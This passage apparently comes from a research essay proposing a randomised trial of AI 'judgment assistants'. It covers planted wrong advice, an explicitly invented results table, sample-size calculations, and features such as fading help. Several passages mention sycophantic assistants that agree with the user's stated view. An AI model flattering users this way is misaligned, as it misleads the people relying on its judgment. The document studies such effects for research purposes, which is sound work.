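The study had no group that worked without AI, so this drop may not reflect dependence. People may have grown bored over the month, or the later items may have been harder. The judgments people made at the start of each session, before the AI appeared, are a cleaner measure. Those fell by 6.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Tiredness may explain part of the larger drop, which appeared only after people had discussed four other items at length. The safest conclusion is that four weeks of dialogue didn't make people noticeably better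 at spotting fake news.

In the proposed trial, participants should take the unaided half of each test first, on a different day from their practice. They should then answer a similar set of questions with whatever help their group had used.

#### Planting wrong advice

At the end of the trial, all participants would see the same prewritten AI answers, some of them wrong. The wrong answers might include a claim that heavy drinking is safe, or a firm verdict on a question nobody can answer. Following them would show overreliance. Bink and colleagues and Marcoccia and colleagues also used wrong answers, but their participants saw few or no correct ones for comparison. Most of the answers in the new trial should be correct. Otherwise participants would do best by distrusting all of them, and an assistant that made people suspicious of everything would appear to have taught them something.

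Researchers can also look for signs of over-reliance in how people work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did quizzes, summaries and trip planning with a model that inserted plausible errors. Those who relied on it too much tended to skip reading the task and to copy whole paragraphs. Researchers who use this method would need to tell participants afterwards which advice was false.

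### A worked example with three invented assistants

Suppose researchers run the trial with three assistants, called Teacher, Crutch and Doubter, and test participants a month after practice. The results below are invented. The first five rows show the percentage of questions participants answered well, and the last two show how often they followed the AI's advice.

| Invented results | No help | Teacher | Crutch | Doubter |
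|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: settled questions | 80 | 82 | 76 | 60 |
| Alone: mixed questions | 40 | 55 | 36 | 25 |
| Alone: unanswerable questions | 35 | 55 | 32 | 85 |
| Alone: average | 52 | 64 | 48 | 57 |
| With the assistant: average | – | 74 | 76 | 58 |
| Followed correct advice | 80 | 82 | 90 | 40 |
| Followed wrong advice | 60 | 35 | 78 | 20 |

A researcher who tested people only with the assistant open would choose Crutch, whose users score two points higher than Teacher's. Without the assistant, Crutch's users do slightly worse than people who never had any help. Teacher's users also score lower without their assistant, as one would expect with any useful tool, but they stay 12 points ahead of the no-help group.

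Doubter's users would score highest on a test with only unanswerable questions, because they say "nobody knows yet" to most questions. That answer is wrong for settled questions, where their scores drop 20 points. A single overall score would hide this drop and count Doubter as a modest success, because its users' average is still five points above the no-help group's.

The results for the planted advice support the same conclusion. Doubter's users follow wrong advice less often than any other group, but they also reject most of the correct advice. They follow correct advice 20 percentage points more often than wrong advice, the same gap as in the no-help group, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad. For Teacher's users the gap is 47 points.

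Two other results could have changed the verdict on Teacher. If its users had scored 64 just after practice but only 52 a month later, they would have learned something and then lost it. If people who read the two-sided text had also scored 64 after a month, the conversation would have added nothing to the text's effect, and publishing the text would be cheaper.

An average score can hide differences between types of question, so researchers should decide in advance what counts as a gain. A reasonable rule is that unaided scores must rise on mixed and unanswerable questions and must not fall by more than five points on settled ones.

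### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Before allowing for dropout, an effect of 0.2 therefore needs about 390 people per group, and an effect of 0.46 needs about 75.

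Mahjabin and Baten reported an effect of 0.46 for their humility dialogue, but measured against the spread of starting scores, it is only about 0.25. Detecting an effect of that size would need about 250 people per group. A test with a few dozen questions would probably be less stable than their questionnaire, so 0.2 is a safer assumption for planning the trial.

Harm may be even harder to detect. If individual scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 25 points, Teacher's gain is about 0.5 standard deviations, but Crutch's loss is only about 0.15 and would take around 700 people per group to detect reliably. A trial just large enough to confirm a gain could easily miss dependence, so its researchers shouldn't report "no significant loss" as good news. The five-point limit on settled questions is 0.2 standard deviations. If there were really no fall, about 390 people per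 group would usually be enough to rule out one larger than that limit.

The four-group design also involves three main comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive. Dividing the 5% risk among them raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the number of people needed per group to about 525. The trial also has to allow for dropout. Mahjabin and Baten lost 14% of their participants in two weeks. Zhao and colleagues got follow-up answers from 442 of 625 people, a loss of 29%, and Rani and colleagues had 67 of their original 105 left after dropout and exclusions. Allowing for a loss of a quarter gives 700 people per group, or 2,800 in total. Rani and colleagues paid $8 per session. At that rate, six sessions per person would cost at most about $134,000 in participant payments.

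Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between groups. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), which ran over several days, more people dropped out of the ChatGPT group than the Google group. The difference could be due to chance, but the ChatGPT users had also reported worse experiences. If impatient people leave the judgment assistant's group, those who remain may seem more thoughtful only because they already were before the trial. Researchers should pay people to take the final test even if they stopped practicing, and analyze them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

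The fixed sessions also mean the trial needs far fewer participants. When Velez and colleagues let people use a chatbot as they liked, only a third of those assigned to hear its covert arguments had heard them after five weeks. Even after the researchers added an economics story and conversation starters to the platform, 40% had heard none by the end. If a treatment reaches only 60% of a group and does nothing for the rest, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.12, and detecting it requires about 1,090 people per group. Ordinary use is worth studying only after a shorter trial has shown that the assistant can help people who use it.

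Some evidence already exists from ordinary use over a much longer period. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes over the same years could have contributed.

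### Why a test of the model isn't a test of its users

AI developers can check whether a model is even-handed without recruiting users. They ask it to argue for and against wine, then have people or another model judge whether the two answers are equally accurate and thorough. This quickly finds one-sided answers, and developers can repeat it for every new version. But it can't show whether users would have asked for both cases, read them, or judged the next question better.

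The fake-news study shows how much people's results with an assistant can differ from their later results without it. Before the study began, Rani and colleagues tried several sets of instructions for the AI and chose the one that led it to classify every item in a small sample correctly. They also removed the six of their 55 news items that it got wrong. Participants therefore practised with a very accurate assistant, but four weeks later they were no better at the task themselves.

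A model can fail a test of balance and still help people, as the mildly sycophantic assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did. Balance is also the wrong standard for settled questions. A model that says heavy drinking is harmful, however the user phrases the question, may score badly on even-handedness, while an assistant like Doubter, which finds some support for both sides of everything, might score very well.

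*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, half of them also had panels that showed questions about their goals and split the task into parts. This half wrote better first briefs, and also better second briefs, when the panels were gone. There was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later.

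They had also learned to give the AI clearer instructions, which may explain why the benefit lasted. But the AI was available for both briefs, so the experiment shows that people can learn to use an assistant better. The proposed trial would test whether they can manage without one. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the experiment.

People with the panels did better work but rated the AI as less helpful and more tiring to use. A developer who kept only the features that users rated highly might have removed the panels.

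### Which features to test first

A trial of a judgment assistant that combines several features wouldn't show which of them mattered. Four features deserve separate tests: asking for the user's view before answering, explaining why sources differ, delaying the verdict, and reducing help over time.

#### Asking for the user's view first

Asking users to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's is the cheapest design to build and has the most evidence behind it, though that evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to commit to a judgment before seeing it. But in a test on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three measures meant to make people think harder didn't work, particularly for those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which students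 who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at the time but gained the most on a later task without it. A trial needs an unaided test to detect that kind of gain.

The time participants are given also affects the results. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who worked alone first and then got AI access showed less bias towards their own side than people who had no AI, as long as they had enough time. When they were rushed, late access helped little, and those who had AI from the start wrote the best essays.

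A sycophantic assistant may simply agree with the user if it knows what they think. To avoid this, the program could record the user's view but withhold it from the model until the model has written its answer. Researchers could compare this version with one that shows the model the user's view first.

#### Explaining why sources differ

Showing sources seems to help somewhat. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, and more confident in their own answers, when the AI listed its sources. However, the AI didn't explain how the sources supported its answer. The weighted account of the wine studies would also explain why the studies' results differ.

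Current models are weak at giving the reasons on each side, so a disappointing result could mean either that explanations don't help or that the model wrote bad ones. The first test should use explanations that experts have written or checked. If those improve people's judgment on new topics, a later test could examine whether a model can write equally good ones.

Researchers could test these first two features together in one trial. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a similar design to test two kinds of prompt, one about assumptions and one about "what if" questions. Participants got one prompt, the other, both or neither. With this design, about 780 people in total are enough to detect an effect of 0.2 for each feature, because everyone counts in both comparisons. Two separate trials would need twice as many. Finding out whether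 the features work better together takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size for each feature.

#### Delaying the verdict

An assistant could also present the evidence for and against each possible answer and withhold its own conclusion until the user has reached one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a version of this called Evaluative AI, which never recommends an answer.

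Delaying the verdict might suit questions with mixed evidence, but it could do harm on settled ones, where a user who leaves early sees a list of points for each side and no conclusion. Users are likely to be impatient, judging by the complaints about the coach that Bink and colleagues tested. The trial should record how many people leave before the verdict and compare their scores on settled questions with those of people who got the answer immediately.

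#### Reducing help over time

Teachers call temporary support "scaffolding" and its gradual withdrawal "fading". *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) cites the education researcher Roy Pea for the idea that withdrawing support distinguishes scaffolded learning from continuing to perform with help. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) summarises research on worked examples, which has found benefits from explaining everything at first and then leaving more and more to the learner.

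For disputed medical questions, the assistant might explain the whole disagreement in the first session. In the next, it could describe the studies but ask the user why their results differ. By the last session, it would give only summaries of the studies and add nothing until the user answered.

It is hard to know when a person is ready for less help. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) calls this the "fading problem" and notes that human teachers have it too. An assistant could reduce its help on a fixed schedule, or it could adjust to what the user does, as the tutor in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) is designed to do. A program can make that adjustment in mathematics by checking each answer, but on a disputed question it would have to judge how well the user had weighed the evidence, and it might mistake fluent writing for good judgment. A fixed schedule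 is therefore better to test first.

Making help slightly less convenient might achieve some of the same effect. In their logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly varied the burden of asking the AI for help, and people asked significantly more often when the burden was low. An assistant could answer immediately at first, then in later sessions require users to write a sentence of their own before it answers.

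Fading should be tested last because it takes several sessions and can only work if the help itself is useful. The comparison group should get the same full help in every session and then lose it suddenly, as the students in the Turkish trial did. If both groups scored equally well a month later, the gradual withdrawal would have made no difference.
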